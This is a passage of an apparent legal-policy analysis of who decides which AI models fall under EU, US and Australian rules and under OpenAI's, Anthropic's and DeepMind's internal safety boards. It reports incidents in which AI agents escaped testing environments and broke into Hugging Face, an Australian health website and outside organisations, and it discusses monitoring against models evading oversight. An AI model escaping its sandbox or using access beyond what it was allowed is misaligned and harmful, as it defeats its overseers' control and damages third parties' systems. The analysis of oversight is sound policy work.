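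Letting an agency make the correction, as SB 1047 proposed, would be quicker but would bring back the problem of a body that can widen its own remit. A compromise would be to let the agency move the line within a range that the legislature sets. The pending federal FRONTIER Act would rely less on numbers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the act would set duties according to what a system can do.

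With a fixed threshold, nobody needs a regulator or a judge to classify a model far from it, such as one that took 10^23 operations to train. Closer to the threshold, the decision depends on the developer that counts the operations and the legislature that updates the number. The legislature's role is easier to defend, because legislators gain less than a regulator does when a law covers more companies. The developer makes the initial decision and has the most to gain from a low count, so a fixed threshold needs an outside check on measurement even if it needs none on interpretation.

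Whether to cover the distilled model would then be a political choice. To cover it, the legislature would have to either lower the threshold below 4×10^25 operations, which would also cover any other models above the new threshold, or restore a phrase like "equivalent capability", which would lead to disputes over what it means.

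## Who decides which AI models a regulator may reach

Under the American state laws, developers count their own operations and only the legislature can move the threshold. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives much more of this work to a regulator. The European Commission, the Union's executive, supervises "providers", the Act's term for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office can request documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

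The Act has two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model presents "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for large-scale dangers such as loss of control, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has a role in almost every step that places a model at the higher level.

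### A presumption that the provider can contest

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model presents systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Training the hypothetical distilled model took 4×10^25 operations, so European law would presumptively cover it without requiring proof that it was equivalent to another model.

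As in the American states, the provider first counts the training computation itself. According to the preamble to the Act, this count should include fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so when a large model writes training text for a smaller one, that computation is added to the smaller model's total. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before the run ends.

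With its notice, the provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, an option the American state laws don't offer. A developer that used 3×10^25 operations to train a mediocre model could submit test results showing how far the model trails its leading competitors. But the provider has to prove its case, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. The extra duties aren't suspended during the wait, so even a provider with a good argument may have to meet them until the Commission decides.

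The Commission rules provisionally when it accepts or rejects a provider's argument, because the provider can challenge a rejection in the EU courts. An acceptance is less likely to reach a judge, since anyone other than the provider would struggle to show that the decision concerned them closely enough to challenge it.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are "equivalent" to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. European lawmakers kept the kind of clause that New York removed. Annex XIII to the Act lists seven criteria for these designations: the model's size, its training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, its reach among businesses and its number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a wide reach once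 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex sets no other thresholds and assigns no weights to the criteria.

Suppose the distilled model had needed only 4×10^24 operations, and the larger model had used another 2×10^24 to write its training text. The total of 6×10^24 would fall below the threshold, so the Commission would have to rely on Annex XIII. It could cite the model's test scores, its popularity, or both. The Act helps with one of the puzzles about equivalence by comparing the model with the most advanced ones, so a model that matched them in 2026 might no longer do so in 2028.

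Designation is also a provisional ruling, but the criteria are so loose that the Commission has considerable latitude before a court would find a mistake. It can use the same power when a provider fails to notify it of a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* reproduces the passage of the preamble that covers this case.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 163* adds that the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider.

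The panel has none of the three powers. It cannot classify a model, and after an alert the Commission "may" investigate but need not. The alert is still useful against under-claiming, because a regulator that prefers to leave a large company alone will find it harder to do so once a group of its own advisers has raised the matter and put their reasons in writing.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give reasons that have arisen since the decision, such as the model having fallen behind newer ones. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has to go to court. Article 52 offers reassessment only for models the Commission designated under Annex XIII, so a provider cannot use it for a model that crossed 10^25 operations, even if that model has since become ordinary.

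The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one or designated any model below the threshold, so nobody yet knows how it interprets "equivalent".

### The power to move the threshold

The Act also lets the Commission change its own remit through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because training has become more efficient, and Article 52 lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII.

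These powers have limits, though none is a numerical range. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time, and can revoke the power. The EU treaties also forbid the legislature to delegate the essential elements of a law. If the Commission lowered the threshold so far that every chatbot counted as a systemic risk, a company could ask the courts to annul the change. Because the Commission can change the threshold only while the Parliament and Council, which set it, consent, its power is milder than the one that worried the German constitutional court.

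Parliament can use its veto to stop the Commission from lowering the threshold too far, but it can't use the veto to make the Commission lower it at all. Preparation has at least begun, and the European Commission (2025) has published six expert reports on classifying models, including one on training thresholds.

The Commission also shapes its remit less formally, through guidelines it issued in July 2025. They treat the use of 10^23 operations in training as a sign that a model which generates text, images or video is general-purpose. A company that improves another company's model normally counts as the provider of a new model if its own training used more than a third of the original computation. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the guidelines offer indicative criteria, not an exhaustive list or a fixed method. They do not bind the courts, but few companies will want to test them there.

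### Models that escape from a test

The first real dispute about the Commission's remit is over models that escape from a test, not over thresholds. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covered escaped models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these insufficient and sent formal requests.

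The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers who read this exemption broadly think it puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but argued that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

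That argument is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company whose agent breaks into someone's servers has not supplied the model to anyone. The people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg gave a better reason, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. This duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. A company could answer that the duty covers only the development of models that later go on sale. That answer would be weaker if the model was already on sale when the test began, because the exemption is for activity before marketing.

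Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more broadly that the Act may reach models that a company never releases. The preamble gives this view some support, because it exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In the second invented case, engineers use an internal model all day to write code. If that code goes into the company's products, the exemption might not apply. However, a preamble only helps to interpret a law and cannot add duties to it.

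The Commission can gather evidence before anyone settles the point. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that requests for information to model providers are legally binding, must state their legal basis and purpose, and can lead to fines if the answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The AI Office sent the first requests on 29 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic sell other models in Europe, so they are providers whatever the status of the models that escaped. They have also signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes commitments on reducing risks and reporting incidents. Refusing to discuss the incidents would therefore be awkward for them, but the code does not widen the Act's scope.

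In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December 2026 or not until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission fines either company, the EU courts will probably have to decide what the exemption covers.

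### What EU judges did with platform designations

No court has yet reviewed a designation under the AI Act, but companies have challenged designations under two older EU laws. The Digital Markets Act restrains "gatekeepers", large companies that control access to customers. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under all three laws, the Commission makes the decision, and meeting a numerical threshold either creates a presumption or is conclusive.

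A company has a little over two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul such a decision. The company can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, brought the case most relevant to the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it exceeds certain thresholds for turnover or market value and for user numbers, but lets it present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it should exceptionally be exempt. Article 52 of the AI Act reuses that phrase. ByteDance argued that most of its market value came from China, that it had no wider set of services to lock users in, and that TikTok was a challenger to Facebook and Instagram. The General Court dismissed the case in July 2024. It held that ByteDance's market value and TikTok's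 European user numbers together showed the company's financial strength, and that TikTok had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram. The court found some errors in the Commission's assessment, but none that would have changed the result.

When ByteDance challenged its designation as a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the General Court examined the evidence in some detail but left the company to prove that it was an exception. Companies can also win such arguments before the Commission, which accepted in 2023 that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gatekeeper services although they passed the thresholds. In 2024 it designated the iPad's operating system, which had eleven times the required number of business users but fell slightly short on end users. Designating an AI model under Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act would involve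 the same kind of judgement, probably with less agreement about what to measure.

The Zalando case was about how to count a website's users. The German fashion retailer sells its own goods and those of other sellers on one website, and the Digital Services Act applies only to the second activity. The Commission counted all of the site's 83 million or so monthly users. Zalando argued for about 30 million, based on the other sellers' share of sales. In September 2025 the General Court upheld the designation because Zalando could not tell which users had seen other sellers' goods. By the same reasoning, a developer that used 1.2×10^25 operations in total and claimed that a quarter of them did not count would need logs to prove it.

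Amazon disputed the rule rather than its user count, arguing that the 45 million threshold caught online shops that pose little systemic risk and that the extra duties infringed its freedom to do business, among other rights. The General Court rejected this in November 2025, holding that the legislature had wide discretion over where to set the threshold. An AI provider that challenged 10^25 operations as a poor measure of danger could expect much the same answer.

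Amazon's case also shows that a temporary order can decide whether a company must comply while it challenges its designation. In September 2023 the president of the General Court excused Amazon from publishing a searchable archive of its advertisements until judgment, because publication would reveal confidential information that no later ruling could make secret again. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice cancelled that relief. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious harm, but thought that a delay of perhaps several years in applying the law mattered more. The duty to publish then applied for about 20 months before the court ruled on the designation. ByteDance had failed to get temporary relief because it did not persuade the judge that the harm would be serious and irreparable.

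The extra duties will therefore usually apply to an AI provider while its case continues. Testing a model and writing reports cost money but leave the provider free to release the model. An order to withdraw a model would do more damage, and a judge might weigh it differently.

The Commission won all three cases but lost another over its method of counting users. The Digital Services Act charges large platforms for their own supervision in proportion to their number of users. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission had set out its counting method in those individual decisions, when the law required a delegated act. The court kept the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this. A provider whose model is close to the threshold of 10^25 operations might try a similar argument if the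 Commission treated its guidelines on counting operations as binding.

This resembles the treatment of MetLife more than a fresh review. EU judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but allow the Commission some latitude on complex technical or economic assessments. In *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. So a designation based on three test scores could fail if the Commission had ignored ten others.

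The Commission has meanwhile used the Digital Services Act to reach an AI product directly. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, but the Act's extra duties for large services apply only to online platforms and search engines. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" and qualifies as a search engine because it answers questions partly by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The number of users was easy to establish, but whether a chatbot with a search function is a search engine is a question of law, on which an EU court would not have to defer to the Commission.

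### High-risk systems, where the provider rules first

The Act treats AI systems differently from the general models they are built on. A system is normally "high-risk" if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets welfare benefits. Under Article 6, though, a provider can decide that a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk because it does not significantly threaten health, safety or rights. For example, the system might only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

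A provider of software that converts job applications into a standard format could fairly call that a narrow procedural task. If the software also ranked the applications by promise, the provider would be wrong to call it that, but it would still be the first to decide how to classify the system. It must document its assessment before selling the system and show it to a national authority on request. An authority with good reason to doubt the assessment can examine the system, reclassify it, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

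The difference probably exists because the Commission can examine a few dozen large models one at a time, but not every recruitment program in Europe. The drawback is that a wrong answer in the provider's favour stands until somebody notices, and the provider has money at stake in each answer.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, which mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems and did not change the procedure in Article 52. According to Help Net Security, the rules for systems with listed purposes will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then, a provider that misclassifies its system avoids no duties, because they do not yet apply.

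National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office now handles those whose provider also developed the underlying model, and those built into very large platforms or search engines. A designation under the Digital Services Act can therefore move a case from one regulator to another. The Commission has designated Reddit, so an AI feature on that site comes under the AI Office even if it runs on another company's model. National authorities lose the case to the Commission, although nobody amended the AI Act or asked for their opinion.

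### Proposals in the United States and Australia

The main federal bill in the United States is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026. Representative Scott Franklin says in a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor, that the bill ties coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" and would reach only a handful of companies. Saxena describes duties that depend on what a system can do, so a company's spending may determine whether the bill covers it, and its systems' capabilities may determine what it has to do.

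A threshold based on research spending would also become outdated, because a fixed sum covers more companies as research costs rise. Whoever can adjust the sum controls the regulator's remit, much as the European Commission does through delegated acts.

PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) reports that the results of independent assessments would go to a federal under secretary and be exempt from freedom of information requests. This secrecy would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to notice if the government had wrongly left out a company. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

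Anthropic has offered Congress a different design, according to a Politico report of 16 October 2026 recounted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the company's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

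The department could not act on the report alone and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that no other agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. The conditions for suspension work like jurisdictional facts, but they also make up the whole of the merits, because a judge who finds an imminent risk of 50 deaths has already decided whether the model is safe.

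Under the draft, an American developer could keep its model running during a dispute until the government won, whereas a European provider normally has to comply while it argues. The draft's approach protects companies from an official who exaggerates a danger. But it seems poorly suited to a danger that is imminent by definition, unless the judge can issue a temporary order within hours.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that restrictions under American export controls cut off access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, and that officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Officials had used an export law to stop a product that Americans also used. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would presumably need a judge's order for a similar halt, if the draft overrides the export rules. The same article points out that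 Anthropic is among the companies its draft would regulate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Australia has announced an AI regulator before deciding what it will regulate. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health department website, and the government learned of it only in September. On 10 November the government promised legal standards for all "frontier AI" companies that want to operate in the country, and a new regulator to enforce them. It defines frontier AI as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability", according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

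Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the questions the Australian government has left open, including whether the legal test will use computation, capability, revenue or something else. A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and companies that train their models abroad could meet this requirement through a network of national safety institutes.

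If Parliament copied the government's definition into the statute, the regulator would have to decide each year which models were at the cutting edge, and a developer could ask a court to decide the question again, as the council did in *Enfield*. A model ranked second in March could be ranked tenth by the hearing. Australia could avoid this by adopting the European combination of a numerical threshold, a chance for developers to rebut it, and a power to designate models. It could easily improve on that combination by setting a deadline for the regulator to answer a rebuttal.

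The table covers the arrangements whose main steps are already in a law or a reported draft.

| Arrangement | Who rules first | Who rules last | How closely | What applies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: model above 10^25 operations | The provider counts, and the Commission rules on any rebuttal | EU courts | Law decided afresh, with some latitude on technical judgements | The extra duties |
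| EU: model designated under Annex XIII | The Commission | EU courts | The same | The extra duties, unless a judge suspends them |
| EU: high-risk system | The provider, subject to correction by a national authority or the AI Office | National or EU courts, with the Court of Justice deciding what the Act means | Varies with the court | The provider's own classification, until an authority changes it |
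| EU: large platform or gatekeeper | The Commission, using the company's figures | EU courts | Detailed check of the evidence, with the burden on a company that claims an exception | The extra duties, after four months for platforms or six for gatekeepers |
| Anthropic's draft: blocking a model | The Commerce Department decides whether to go to court | Federal courts | A judge must approve any suspension | The model stays in use |

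## Who decides what a company's internal safety board may review

At an AI company, the people who set a safety board's remit usually run the business the board reviews. They may also choose its members, control what information it receives and rewrite its charter. Whether the board can judge the limits of its own remit therefore depends on a few sentences in company documents. OpenAI's documents are unusually detailed, partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware wanted written commitments before they let the company restructure in 2025.

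OpenAI has two internal safety bodies. The Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders who recommend safeguards for new models. The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, sets the advisory group's remit. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold, unless an earlier safeguards report covers the risks. Its examples include every frontier model the company plans to offer to outsiders, and significant agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only its staff use.

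The hypothetical distilled model could also be a borderline case here. OpenAI ordinarily requires no new safeguards for a model distilled from one that had not crossed its "High" threshold, the lower of its two danger levels, unless it has reason to think capability has jumped. That presumption does not cover a model distilled from one that had crossed the threshold.

If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group makes "the final determination", a written grant of competence-competence that the invented safety board lacks. But the rest of the framework makes this determination much less final. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The chief executive also decides whether to deploy a model, and can do so without the group.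 If the group ruled that the framework covered the distilled model, the chief executive could accept that ruling and still release the model. Only the board of directors could then reverse the release decision.

The group's power also depends on someone noticing the ambiguity. A product team that thinks a model is clearly outside the framework has no reason to ask the group about it. Any employee can report a suspected violation, but the employee would have to know about the model and read the framework differently from the team.

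A ruling on coverage matters only as much as the duties that follow from it. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework allows, demands or discourages, and reached the conclusion in their title. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rated the 2025 version better than its predecessor but too vague to be much of a commitment. If these critics are right, the chief executive has little reason to dispute coverage with the advisory group, because conceding it commits the company to little.

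### The committee of directors

When OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee's role was to make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described a larger role that September. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for "major model releases", and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the power to delay as the committee's own. Under the earlier description, a committee that wanted to stop a launch might have needed the support of the other directors.

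The announcement's phrase "major model releases" is very close to the invented charter's, and would leave the same doubt about whether it covers a model that only engineers use. The board's formal resolution of 15 September 2024 is broader. As quoted in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), it covers safety practices in "model development and deployment". A committee member who wanted to examine an internal model would do better to cite the resolution than the announcement.

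The memorandum dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and they used their power to oppose the change to secure protections for the committee. Under the California memorandum and the parallel terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee therefore keeps its authority over a model even if the advisory group finds that the model is below every threshold. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the commercial company,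 but he can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

California also required a contract between the nonprofit and the commercial company that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions "relating to safety and security". The nonprofit's power depends largely on how broadly that phrase is read. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over the restructuring, concluded that the nonprofit controls safety and security decisions but otherwise can do little more than choose and remove the commercial company's directors. The phrase also determines when those directors must consider only the company's mission and ignore shareholders' profits.

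Suppose the commercial company wants to double the number of engineers who use a powerful internal model. If this is a decision about productivity, the directors can weigh profit and don't need the committee's approval, but if it is about safety, they must ignore profit and the committee can refuse. The memorandum has no rule on who classifies the decision. It does have a rule for disagreements about how much staff time and technology the nonprofit reasonably needs from the company, in which the nonprofit board's determination "shall control". A lawyer for the company could argue that the drafters knew how to give the nonprofit the last word and chose not to do so for classification. The contract between the two organisations may include a rule on this, since the memorandum only outlines what that contract must contain.

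Without such a rule, the dispute would probably go to the nonprofit's board, which created the committee and can presumably change its powers. Delaware required only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the commercial company's board, so many of the people settling the dispute could also be directors of the company involved in it.

California's attorney general could take a dispute about the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. The committee is not a party to the memorandum, so it would have to persuade the attorney general to act. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. This requirement would cover an amendment deleting the word "development", but perhaps not a decision to interpret the existing words more narrowly.

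Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in an interview with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But they reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, so the episode supports a milder version of his complaint, that a board may have the legal power to overrule a company but be unable to bear the consequences of using it.

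### Training runs and internal use

OpenAI had not released the agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a safety board with authority only over releases could not have reviewed it before the attack.

OpenAI's framework already covered some models still in development. It required security controls for those at the High level and full safeguards for those at Critical, the higher danger level. The company could also select an unfinished model for review if forecasts suggested that it might pose a severe risk before release. But in each case, someone at OpenAI first had to judge that the model was dangerous enough.

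OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of models with tools. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning, and of all tests involving tools, for models above a certain capability. For Astra, a forthcoming model that might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it required monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computation as the work it covered. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

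The August announcement does not show whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered the pause, approved it or learned of it afterwards, but it does show how much the company controls the rules its boards apply. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it in August, when models were already approaching or reaching that level. The existing framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued some work on Astra under the new controls and kept a significant number of other tasks paused. It could fairly say that the new controls were the missing safeguards, but it was both writing the standard and deciding whether it had met it.

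In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The invented company's internal model would clearly fall within this scheme, because OpenAI counts employees' practical work with a model as internal deployment. But OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so company staff can choose which decisions either body sees.

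The California memorandum lets the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models". The company could argue that halting a release is therefore the strongest order the committee can give, so it cannot stop a training run. The committee could answer that taking a dangerous model away from engineers is also a safeguard, and that its right of approval extends to development. The committee's reading seems better, because the 2024 resolution expressly mentions development. But the memorandum also ties the right of approval to "current practice" before the restructuring, which outsiders cannot see. If the committee had never reviewed a training run, the company could cite that history to support its own reading.

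Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September, seems unlikely to favour a narrow reading of the committee's remit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He connected that risk to automating AI research, which a company could do entirely with internal models. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board, so at least two committee members can now hear about internal projects when that board's directors do.

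### Two disputes over wording

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it normally describes a model's safety tests. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. On 15 April, OpenAI published the current version of its framework. Under that version, every frontier model that OpenAI plans to offer to outsiders is subject to review, but the framework does not define "frontier model" and gives only two examples, o1 and o3.

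OpenAI may have been right that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. It was better at coding than some of the company's earlier models but weaker at reasoning than o3. The objection is that OpenAI chose the term, applied it to its own product and relied on it to withhold the test results that outsiders would have needed to disagree. It published some safety results for the model a month later. The computation threshold in California's SB 53 has since reduced the company's freedom to decide which models count as frontier, although OpenAI can still use its own definition for anything it promises beyond the law.

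The second dispute was about which safeguards a covered model required. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's safety framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. It accused the company of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

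Both sides could find support in the framework's table of risks. One column describes the dangers of a model with High cyber capability, including that it could defeat OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The next column, which lists the safeguards, requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use and does not mention autonomy. The watchdog relied on the safeguards column as written, while OpenAI read the autonomy condition from the first column into it.

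The watchdog's reading fits the words better, because a reader would look for what the company must do in the column of requirements. OpenAI's reading makes some sense of the table's purpose, since the safeguards are supposed to address the risks beside them. An appendix allows OpenAI to meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model cannot act autonomously, so evidence about autonomy might have been enough even on the watchdog's reading. But OpenAI would have had to set out that evidence in a safeguards report and assess whether it was strong enough.

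OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It assumed the model had the cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but for autonomy it relied on the model not having shown the ability in tests. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

The framework gives the advisory group the final decision on whether a model is covered, but not on what the framework requires for a model that is plainly covered. That left the company's leadership to interpret the requirements. A California court could in principle have corrected the leadership's interpretation in a lawsuit brought by the attorney general, but no court appears to have ruled on the point.

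A similar complaint would be harder to bring now. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California and the European Union. The company now offers this document, not the older Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The new framework's coverage follows the legal definitions, and its threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far lower than the older document's. But it covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight, and it doesn't contain the safeguard requirement that the watchdog cited. By moving its legal commitments to a new document, OpenAI has probably left its broader promises about internal use outside the attorney general's reach. The Safety and Security Committee sees material updates to the new policy "for oversight",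 while the company's lawyers manage the process for changing it.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of the directors. Their influence comes from choosing the people who oversee the chief executive, and they don't approve individual models.

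This arrangement largely avoids disputes about scope. The trust elects directors and has no remit over models, so it cannot wrongly claim one for review, and that power does not depend on whether an internal tool counts as a "release". But replacing a director is a slow and indirect way to stop a dangerous training run. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

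Decisions about particular models fall under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026. It relies on periodic risk reports about the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the main decisions, including whether a model is capable enough to need stronger protection. The board of directors approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The people who build the models decide first whether a duty applies, as at OpenAI, but outsiders largely choose the directors who can overrule them.

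Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that when a model reached a warning level for a dangerous capability, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would approve the response. It listed these two councils and a third at Google as examples, joined by "and/or". An outsider cannot tell from this wording which council would take a case, or what would happen if two disagreed. The company does not appear to have published a charter for either DeepMind council.

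| Body | Who sets its remit | Who decides whether a model falls inside | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, through the Preparedness Framework | The group, in unclear cases | The chief executive on deployment, and the board on any decision |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board, subject to promises to two attorneys general | No published rule | Probably the nonprofit's board, or a court if the attorney general sues |
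| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The board of directors, after consulting the trust | The officer and the chief executive | The board of directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust agreement and the company's charter | Rarely arises, because the trust elects directors instead of reviewing models | A large supermajority of shareholders |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google | No published rule | No published rule |

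### The power to declare artificial general intelligence

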